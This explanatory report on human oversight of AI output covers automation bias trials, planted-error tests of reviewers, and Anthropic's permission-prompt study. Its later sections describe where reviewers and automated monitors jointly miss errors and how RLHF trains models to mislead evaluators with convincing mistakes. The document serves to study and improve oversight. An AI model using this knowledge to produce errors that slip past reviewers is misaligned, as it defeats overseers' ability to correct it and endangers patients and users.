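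Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians began to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. In the judge-first group, confidence in the unaided answers had clearly fallen by the third block, although the answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI had not clearly fallen until the fourth. This fits the idea that the 96% figure led physicians to give the AI more authority than they gave themselves. But participants rated their confidence ten times per block and their trust only twice, so a small fall in confidence would have been easier to detect. Confidence in the final answers and trust in the AI also fell by similar amounts over the experiment, 0.35 and 0.37 points on five-point scales.

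Deferring to the AI was also reasonable, given what the researchers had told the physicians. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 22% of recordings, and the AI will be right in 86% of those disagreements. A physician who believes the 96% figure should therefore usually switch to the AI's answer, but should stop believing the figure if disagreements become far more common.

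Here the recorded first answers could have helped. The same physician would usually disagree with the AI on about two recordings in ten, but on about eight in ten once the AI was always wrong. At the usual rate, eight or more disagreements in a block of ten would happen by chance less than once in 5,000 blocks. Software can keep count of the disagreements, which a physician listening to one heart at a time may not do. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) similarly compares first and final answers to measure how much people rely on AI. A sudden rise in disagreement gives the hospital a reason to investigate, though it does not show whether the AI or the reviewer has changed. The hospital would lose this signal if reviewers saw the AI's answer first, because their own answers would already have moved towards it.

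The design limits how far the results apply to hospitals. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results. The AI became completely wrong just as the sound and picture stopped matching, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Real faults may be subtler or come and go. Participants also had no other information about the patient, such as vital signs, to check the AI against.

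### How far wrong advice misleads doctors

An older study of mammograms found much larger effects. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
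|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time. The gaps in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions include any benefit from the right ones, so they overstate the harm compared with having no AI. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have taught the radiologists to trust a system that was wrong on 30% of the images that followed.

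A better system can instead improve overall results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial with about 106,000 participants, in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 people, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists may still have repeated some of the AI's mistakes, but its help in other cases outweighed them.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

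Physicians offered error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered some flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points on average. That is a large effect for advice that physicians could ignore, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted it. But every physician in the trial had AI advice available, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

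In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), the same team tried to reduce the harm. They randomised 72 physicians with AI training to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without a "nudge", which showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each recommendation. In both groups, three of the six recommendations contained errors. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

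Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is promising, but a red light gave physicians a second opinion from three models as well as a reminder to be careful, and the trial cannot separate their effects. The researchers also inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice by hand. Models may detect planted errors more easily than errors they would make themselves, and GPT-5.1 was one of the three models behind the light. The light might therefore stay green more often when the mistakes are ChatGPT's own. That could make physicians more confident in wrong advice, much as the green ticks in the agent display made people more confident when they approved wrong answers.

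The reviewers in these studies had very different ways to resist bad advice. Yan's trainee teachers could reread the scenario and find the detail that contradicted the AI. The physicians in the nudge trial had a separate warning about each case. The physicians listening to heart sounds could replay the recording, but that only gave them the same impression again, and they had been told that the AI was nearly always right. Judging first may work only when reviewers can find a reason to stand by their answer. This is a guess based on comparing quite different studies, since no experiment has directly varied whether reviewers can find such a reason.

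### Whether labelling advice as AI-made helps

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether an "AI-generated" label makes reviewers more careful. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were right and the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one was right and the fair grade was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had suggested the grade and others that an AI system had.

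When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggested grade was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference.

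The suggestion itself may have mattered more than its source. Even when the suggestion carried a colleague's name, teachers who only had to count correct answers gave grades that were, on average, well short of the fair grade. The experiment had no group that graded the work without a suggestion, so it does not show how much of the shortfall was due to anchoring.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers took harshness as a sign that the AI was competent. This explanation is less secure than the main result, because teachers gave their opinions of the grader after choosing a grade. They also rated the AI's ability below a colleague's, even when the AI was harsh. The effect appeared among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain. An organisation should not assume that its keenest AI users will be its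 most sceptical reviewers.

Other experiments also suggest that labels do little. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes a study in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it carried an AI label, but relied on it just as much and were no more or less accurate. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) bases the finding in its title on a survey experiment with 1,601 people. So a label can change what people think of advice without changing how they use it. Although the label is not a safeguard, reviewers should still know when an AI produced the work, because its likely mistakes differ from a colleague's.

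### Choosing the order and the label

The best order depends mainly on whether reviewers can form a useful judgment alone and on how well the AI does the same task.

| Kind of work | Order | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A short judgment that reviewers make about as well as the AI | Reviewer first, and a second person settles disagreements | Classifying a heart sound |
| A short judgment that the AI makes much better in recent tests | AI first, but reviewer first on a random sample | Matching invoices to orders |
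| A search for something easy to miss | Reviewer searches first, then sees what the AI marked | Looking for cancers on a mammogram |
| A long report or program | Reviewer writes down requirements and key estimates first | The hospital's scheduling report |
| Work that the reviewer cannot judge | Find another reviewer before choosing an order | The Go code that P15 approved |

In the heart-sound experiment, physicians gave up correct answers when they could revise them. An organisation can avoid this by keeping the first answer and sending disagreements to a second person, who sees both answers without learning which came from the AI. If 22% of cases led to disagreement, the second person would have to review all of those. No trial described here has tested this arrangement, so an organisation should compare its accuracy with the deference baseline before adopting it.

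When the AI is much better than the reviewers, asking them to judge every case before they see the AI's output takes time and may lower accuracy. Having them judge a random sample this way is enough to keep them in practice and to show whether disagreement is rising. An organisation may also want reviewers to judge first in the few cases where an error would be especially harmful.

Before reading a 30-page report, reviewers can write down their own estimates and standards for the points that matter most, even though they can't write their own version of all of it. The theatre nurse can estimate the preparation time. The medical director can state how large a fall in overruns would justify the purchase and what result would rule it out. Before seeing a program's code, the reviewer can write the tests it must pass. Each of these gives the reviewer something to compare the AI's work with and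 makes it harder to lower the standard afterwards without noticing.

What reviewers see beside the AI's answer also affects how well they judge it. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning from a language model helped them most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, however, reasoning misled people when the assistant was wrong. The results may differ because the radiologists could compare each step with the scan. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. By that standard, reviewers should see the reasoning if they can quickly check its steps, and otherwise only the evidence.

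A useful label shows reviewers how often this kind of answer was right in recent, similar cases. A single accuracy figure can mislead even when it is correct. The physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' study learned that the AI detected 97% of abnormal heart sounds and correctly cleared 89% of normal ones. If one patient in ten has an abnormal heart sound, a system with those rates will be right about 99.6% of the time when it answers "normal" but only about half the time when it answers "abnormal". Reviewers who see those last two figures know which answers to question. The hospital should recalculate the figures whenever the software or the mix of patients changes.

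## Testing reviewers with planted errors and estimating what gets through

The hospital also needs to know how often its reviewers stop a wrong answer, and it cannot learn this from approval records. Suppose an AI system drafts the hospital's discharge letters, and doctors approve 97% of them. If 3% of the drafts were wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would a doctor who rejected 3% at random without reading any.

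A change in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who regularly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of reviews and the last. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because growing trust alone would not make people comment less. But better code also needs fewer comments, and the agents received updates during the study period. The researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved.

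Reviewers' confidence is no better a guide. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers check an AI agent's code, some of which contained defects that the visible tests did not catch. They fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The researchers could count the missed defects because they had planted them. An organisation can do the same by planting known errors among real outputs. The share of these errors that reviewers stop estimates their detection rate. The organisation can also mix in outputs that experts have confirmed as sound, and the share of those that reviewers reject gives the false rejection rate.

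Airports have long tested their staff this way. Software adds stored images of guns and bombs to the X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, cite typical catch rates of 80% to 90%. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that clinical laboratories in the United States must likewise process samples whose results the examiners know but the laboratory does not.

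### How to plant errors

The best planted errors are copies of real ones. The hospital can take mistakes found through complaints or audits and recreate them in new letters. Invented errors often look out of place. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used an AI model to insert contradictions into scientific papers, and human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit the surrounding sentences. Every AI review system in the study did worse on real mistakes than on the planted ones. Airport screeners also rated about a third of the planted images used to test them as showing a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

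Someone outside the review team should check each planted error before reviewers see it. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a good procedure. Experts see an original experiment design beside an altered one and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it was fair and serious enough to matter. If two doctors cannot tell which letter contains the error, or think the error would make no difference to the patient, the hospital should not count it against a reviewer who approves the letter.

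The set should also include omissions, such as a letter that leaves out an allergy. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions of information. People may not share this weakness, but a test with only wrong doses and misspelled drug names would not detect it.

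A planted error must not cause harm if the reviewer approves it. The hospital can alter only the copy on the doctor's screen and send the patient's family doctor the genuine letter after a separate review. One person should keep a list of the altered letters and confirm each day that none has been sent. The doctor should be told about the test immediately after giving a verdict, so that they don't phone a patient about a dose nobody prescribed.

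Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which letters are tests. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how often reviewers catch errors in their normal work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Planted letters should therefore be rare and arrive through the usual queue at ordinary times.

Frequent planting can also change the behaviour that the hospital wants to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls, when only one display in ten contained a T. Students found more of the Ts in these ordinary displays when the researchers added test displays that always contained a T and gave feedback after each test. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit went mainly to the kind that appeared more often in the tests. Planting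 wrong doses may therefore make doctors better at finding wrong doses, and their score would then overstate how well they find missing allergies. The hospital can guard against this by regularly changing the kinds of error it plants.

The record of each test should show the kind of error, the reviewer, the time, how many letters the reviewer had already read and the reason for the verdict. The reason matters because a doctor may reject a letter for its clumsy wording without noticing the wrong dose in it. The records must also be complete. In 2016 the US government's audit office, GAO, reported that airports had not sent all their planted-image results to the national database, partly because some software could not upload them automatically. A national average based on incomplete results could be too high or too low.

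Testing has to continue because reviewers, software and workloads change, and one good result may not hold for even a day. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some defects made the visible tests fail, which alerted participants that the agent could be wrong. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects on the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A warning may therefore make people careful only briefly, though the numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty.

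Before each round, the hospital should decide what result would count as failure and what it would then do. Otherwise, the hospital could easily dismiss a poor score as the result of a bad week. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly advises teams to decide in advance what observation would show that a human check works.

### Anthropic's permission-prompt study

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention that these constant requests cause. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that in effect let it run any command without asking.

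Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people review these requests. The company published it in August to support making auto mode the default in its own product. In this mode, an automated check approves or blocks each action in place of the user.

A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the genuine one. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving the command did no damage.

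The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

The gap is far too large to be due to chance. The commands were clearly dangerous, so people might do even worse with subtle ones. But the testers had no code of their own to lose. The article does not report how often they refused safe commands, and a tester who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have scored just as well. The fall over a session fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. The article also does not explain how the researchers chose when the command would appear.

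The study measured ordinary approval, which may be much worse than careful review. Anthropic still recommends that people personally check high-stakes changes to live systems. Its earlier article called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who already examines every action carefully.

People did much better than Anthropic's testers in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved actions one at a time stopped about 60% of these. They saw few prompts, many of them for actions they should refuse, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

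Reducing the number of prompts did not help in that experiment. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of unwanted actions that the group stopped was 20 percentage points lower. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

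The content of approval prompts may matter more than their number. Claude Code users rejected only 3% of requests to take a single action, but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A plan gives users more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that prompts for single commands usually give the least information, often just the command itself. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

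The 39% doesn't measure how often users detect dangerous plans, because they may also reject a safe plan when they prefer another approach. It suggests that people read plans more closely, but it isn't evidence that they notice dangerous ones. Anthropic could test this by planting a dangerous step in a plan, as it did with single commands.

### Errors that both checks miss

An organisation could use people and an automated check together, and block any command that either rejects. In Anthropic's figures, testers stopped 143 commands. Auto mode also stopped 137 of these, so adding people to auto mode would have blocked 6 more. Auto mode stopped another 800 commands that testers approved, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

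| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode also caught, but only about 5% of those it missed. For an organisation deciding whether to add people behind an automated check, the 5% rate is the relevant one, because the testers' overall detection rate of 13.6% makes people look more useful than they would be. People who saw only a few difficult cases might examine them more carefully, but Anthropic did not test this.

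Multiplying the miss rates of two checks underestimates what gets past both if they tend to miss the same errors. Here, multiplying gives 86.4% × 11.0% = 9.5%, or about 100 commands, when the true number was 110. The difference is small only because testers missed most commands of every kind. With better checks, it can be much larger. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors, so that multiplying gives 1%. Suppose also that one error in ten is hard, that each check misses 82% of the hard errors and 2% of the easy ones, and that the checks otherwise fail independently. Each check misses 10% overall, but both miss 6.8%, nearly seven times the estimate.

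Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains this with a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for computer programs. Every error has some chance of getting past each check. If m₁ and m₂ are the average chances for the two checks, then

share of errors that both miss = m₁ × m₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive when errors that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other too, and the simple product leaves it out. Using separate teams does not remove the problem. Ghanem describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. People with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same difficult parts.

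An organisation can multiply the miss rates of two checks if it measures the second only on errors that passed the first. Auto mode missed 11.0% of the commands and testers missed 94.8% of those, so 10.4% got past both. The simplest way to get the combined rate right is to send planted errors through the whole process and count how many are missed.

Ghanem also proposes a ratio that shows whether planted errors are too easy. The ratio is a reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors divided by their miss rate on errors from another source. If doctors miss 20% of planted errors but 50% of the AI's own errors, the ratio is 2.5, and the planted test makes them look much better than they are. To calculate the ratio, the hospital needs some of the AI's real errors, which it can collect when a pharmacist or a later event reveals them.

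### The error rate after review

A detection rate does not by itself show how safe the approved letters are. That also depends on how many drafts were wrong to begin with. Let e be the AI's error rate, d the detection rate and f the false rejection rate. The share of approved outputs that are wrong is then

e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The share of approved outputs that are wrong is the number of wrong outputs reviewers approve divided by the total they approve. Suppose 5% of letters are wrong (e), and reviewers stop 60% of the wrong letters (d) and 2% of the sound ones (f). Of 1,000 letters, 50 are wrong, and reviewers stop 30 of them and approve 20. They also approve 931 of the 950 sound letters, so 20 of the 951 approved letters, or 2.1%, are wrong. At the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers, the figure would be 4.4%, only slightly below the 5% before review.

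This error rate covers only the approved letters. Whether review also beats the deference baseline depends on what happens to the 49 letters that reviewers rejected, 19 of which were sound.

The hospital may not know e, because nobody has checked all the drafts. Once planted tests have supplied d and f, however, the approval records become useful. If R is the share of real drafts that reviewers reject, then R = ed + (1 − e)f, which rearranges to

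e = (R − f) / (d − f)

In the example, reviewers reject 4.9% of letters, so e = (0.049 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 5%.

The result is sensitive to how realistic the planted errors are. Suppose doctors catch 60% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones. With the same rejection rate, about 7.6% of drafts were wrong, and 4.8% of approved letters are wrong. The hospital would believe that the error rate among approved letters was less than half the true rate. A small mistake in estimating f also matters, because most rejections in a reliable system may be of sound work.

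### How many planted errors are enough

A reviewer who misses a quarter of all errors would still catch ten planted errors out of ten about one time in 18, so a perfect score on a test that small is weak evidence of a low miss rate. If reviewers miss a share m of errors, they catch all of n planted errors with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. For m = 5%, this probability first falls below 5% at n = 59. So if reviewers catch 60 planted errors out of 60, the hospital can be 95% confident that their miss rate on errors of that kind is below 5%.

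A stricter target needs a much larger test. If reviewers catch every planted error, the number required is roughly 3 divided by the target miss rate, so a target of 1% takes about 300. Even one miss raises the number. To support a miss rate below 5%, the hospital would need 93 planted errors if reviewers missed one, and 124 if they missed two. If they missed three out of 60, the observed miss rate would be 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%.

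The hospital can spread the 60 planted errors across the whole team if it wants to judge the team, but that leaves too few to judge individual doctors. If eight doctors share them, each sees seven or eight, and a doctor who catches seven out of seven could still have a miss rate of up to 35%. The errors must also be varied, because a test made up entirely of misplaced decimal points would show only that doctors notice that kind of error.

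Such a test takes a long time if planted letters are kept rare. If a doctor reads 30 letters a day and one in 100 is planted, the doctor would need 200 working days to see 60 planted letters. The hospital could plant more, but that might make doctors unusually alert. It could also pool its results with other hospitals that use the same software, provided their doctors work under similar conditions. The hospital may have to start again after a major software update, since the old planted errors may no longer resemble the system's mistakes.

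### Review capacity

Detection rates measured at one workload may not hold at another. *Flow-by-Flow* expresses the limit on proper review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L the time each needs for a proper review, and C the reviewers' total time. If doctors have 60 hours a week to review discharge letters and need six minutes for each, they can review 600. If the AI helps the hospital produce 1,000 letters a week, the doctors can review 60% properly or give each one 3.6 minutes.

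With 5% of letters wrong and a detection rate of 60%, the doctors used to stop 18 errors a week and miss 12. If they now review 600 of the 1,000 letters, chosen at random, they still stop 18 but let 32 through. Skimming all 1,000 would stop more errors only if the doctors caught more than 36% of them at the faster pace. Planted errors can be used to measure the detection rate at both speeds.

The hospital might not notice the change, because its records would contain 18 caught errors per week both before and after. *Flow-by-Flow* argues more generally that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors increase with volume. Hiring helps only for a while if the volume keeps growing. By the paper's calculation, doubling capacity offsets about 2.6 years of workload growth at 30% a year.

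AI companies have a more extreme version of this problem. According to Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of its agents' work each week, and people read about 50 after AI filters and summarises them further. At that rate, reviewers would need nearly two years to read 5,000 records from an incident, though they would presumably speed up in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting faults in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. They report that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Testing only how well people read those 50 records would miss every fault that never reached the reviewers.

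### Choosing which outputs to review

When reviewers cannot check everything, choosing well what to check can help more than adding review hours. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the audits and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, a person had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Systems with nearly equal accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how easily an organisation can pick out their wrong answers.

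The researchers chose each selection rule on one set of cases and tested it on another. A rule can fit the first set by luck, so the hospital could choose its rule using last year's letters and test it on this year's before relying on it.

A rule for choosing which answers a person should check may work with one system and fail with another, even if the two are almost equally accurate. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used eight setups of OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort questions from the British Parliament by topic. Their accuracy differed by only about two percentage points. But a rule that sent every answer scoring below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of answers from one setup and 41.0% from another.

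Another common practice is to call in a person when systems disagree, but this misses errors that the systems share. All eight of Yorke's setups agreed with each other but not with the human coders on 191 of 1,199 questions. A reviewer who saw only the questions on which the setups disagreed would have seen none of these. The hospital should therefore also review a random sample of the letters that its rule would let through. The errors found in that sample give an estimate of how many the rule misses, but the estimate covers only the kinds of error that doctors can recognise.

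The harm an error could do should also affect the choice. For agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding others. It also recommends making actions easy to undo, so people do not have to catch every problem in advance. A discharge letter is harder to undo once a patient has acted on it, so the hospital might review every letter that changes a high-risk drug and only a sample of the rest.

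### Errors that nobody thinks to plant

People can plant only the kinds of error they think of. The hospital can widen the range by asking pharmacists, patients and doctors from other departments to suggest errors, and by adding each new kind it discovers. It can also record how often a real error is of a kind it had never planted. If five of the last 20 real errors were of such a kind, its tests were leaving out a substantial part of the problem. But this count includes only errors that someone discovered.

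Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population by marking and releasing the fish from one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. The same method can estimate the total number of errors in a piece of work by multiplying the numbers found in each of two checks and dividing by the number found in both. If many of the errors found in one check were missed in the other, many more probably remain.

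Estimating missed errors from the overlap between two checks assumes that an error one check misses is no harder than usual for the other to find. If the checks share blind spots, the estimate can be far too low. In Anthropic's figures, one check caught 937 dangerous commands and the other caught 143, including 137 that the first had also caught. The estimated total is 937 × 143 / 137, or about 978 dangerous commands, of which 35 would have escaped both checks. There were actually 1,053, and 110 escaped.

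The extreme case is an error that nobody can conceive of, because neither check will find it and it won't affect the overlap between them. A physicist can plant a wrong sign in a familiar derivation, but cannot plant a mistake that depends on physics no one yet understands. A high detection rate on planted errors is therefore weak evidence about AI research that goes beyond what its reviewers know. The evidence is weaker still if developers train the AI on those reviewers' verdicts, since training then favours errors that the reviewers approve.

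## When the AI learns from its reviewers or tries to persuade them

The company that supplies the hospital's letter-writing software could use the doctors' verdicts to improve it, by training it to imitate the letters they approve and avoid ones like those they reject. This takes little extra work, since the doctors review the letters anyway, and it will probably remove many errors. But doctors also approve letters with errors they miss, so training rewards those errors too. Tests of the doctors before training may then poorly predict how well they check the system afterwards.

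AI models usually learn from reviewers through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs and train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early failure of training on human feedback. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people rated videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people thought it had grasped the ball and gave it good ratings, which rewarded the wrong behaviour. The system had no concept of deceiving anyone.

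### How training changes the errors that remain

Suppose 8% of the hospital's letters contain a visible error, such as a dose ten times too high, and doctors catch 90% of these. Another 2% contain a subtle error, such as a missing allergy, and doctors catch 10% of those. The table compares this starting point with two possible results of training.

| Share of all letters, except in the last row | Before training | Training removes nine tenths of visible errors | The same, but subtle errors double |
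|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Subtle errors | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Errors that doctors catch | 7.4% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Errors that doctors miss | 2.6% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Detection rate | 74% | 33% | 23% |

In the first result, the detection rate falls by more than half, but patients are safer because the software now makes few of the errors that are easy to catch. The doctors are as good at catching each kind of error as before. A manager who looked only at the detection rate would wrongly blame the doctors for the drop.

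In the second result, training has cut the total share of wrong letters from 10% to 4.8%, but more wrong letters get past the doctors than before. The hospital could hardly tell this from the first result by looking at its records, because doctors reject about 1% of letters in both.

Old planted errors would not reveal the difference either. If the planted set keeps the original mix of four visible errors to one subtle one, doctors will still catch 74% of them. If doctors never reject a correct letter, the hospital would calculate from this detection rate and a 1.1% rejection rate that 1.5% of drafts are wrong and that doctors miss errors in 0.4% of all letters. The true figures are 4.8% and 3.7%.

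Whether subtle errors increase depends partly on what else the AI could write. Suppose doctors approve 98% of correct letters and 90% of letters that omit an allergy. If the AI has the patient's allergy list, training pushes it weakly towards the correct letter. If it never receives the list, it cannot write a correct letter for a patient with an allergy, and the best it can do is leave a marked gap for the doctor to fill. But if doctors approve only half of the letters with gaps, training will favour a letter that looks complete but doesn't mention allergies, even without any intent to deceive.

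### Experiments on training for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes people worse at judging AI output. They trained small models on two tasks, answering two-choice questions about the stories in QuALITY and arguing for the answer, and writing programs to solve problems from the APPS collection.

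For the story questions, the researchers compared two reward models. The "general" one learned from people's preferences between chatbot answers, and the "specific" one from people's judgments of arguments about such stories. For programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They based this on a pilot in which people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

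People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the story questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per judgment and could consult the story. For the programs, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per judgment and could write and run their own tests.

| | Stories, general reward | Stories, specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
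| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Human verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved, so the extra approval came mostly from more convincing mistakes. The evaluators used the full three minutes on stories both times and spent slightly longer on programs after training, so less effort does not explain the change. The story model had become better at inventing evidence and keeping its arguments consistent. Wrong programs had become harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

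When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often. The researchers also tested a detection method that had been nearly perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own models. A check that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore fail on errors that arise by accident.

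A later replication casts doubt on part of the study. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models for the story questions never saw the stories. The model in training saw only the beginning of each story, which in nearly nine cases out of ten did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model could seldom know the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so the reward model could mainly reward plausibility.

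Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The original result may therefore depend on the older model or its instructions as well as on the missing text.

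Wen and colleagues replied, in a forum version of the critique, that the flawed reward was part of their design, since people with little time cannot check a long story either. That is a reasonable defence of the weak judge, but it is less convincing for the model in training, because a developer who wanted right answers would normally supply the full text. Wen and colleagues answered that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this.

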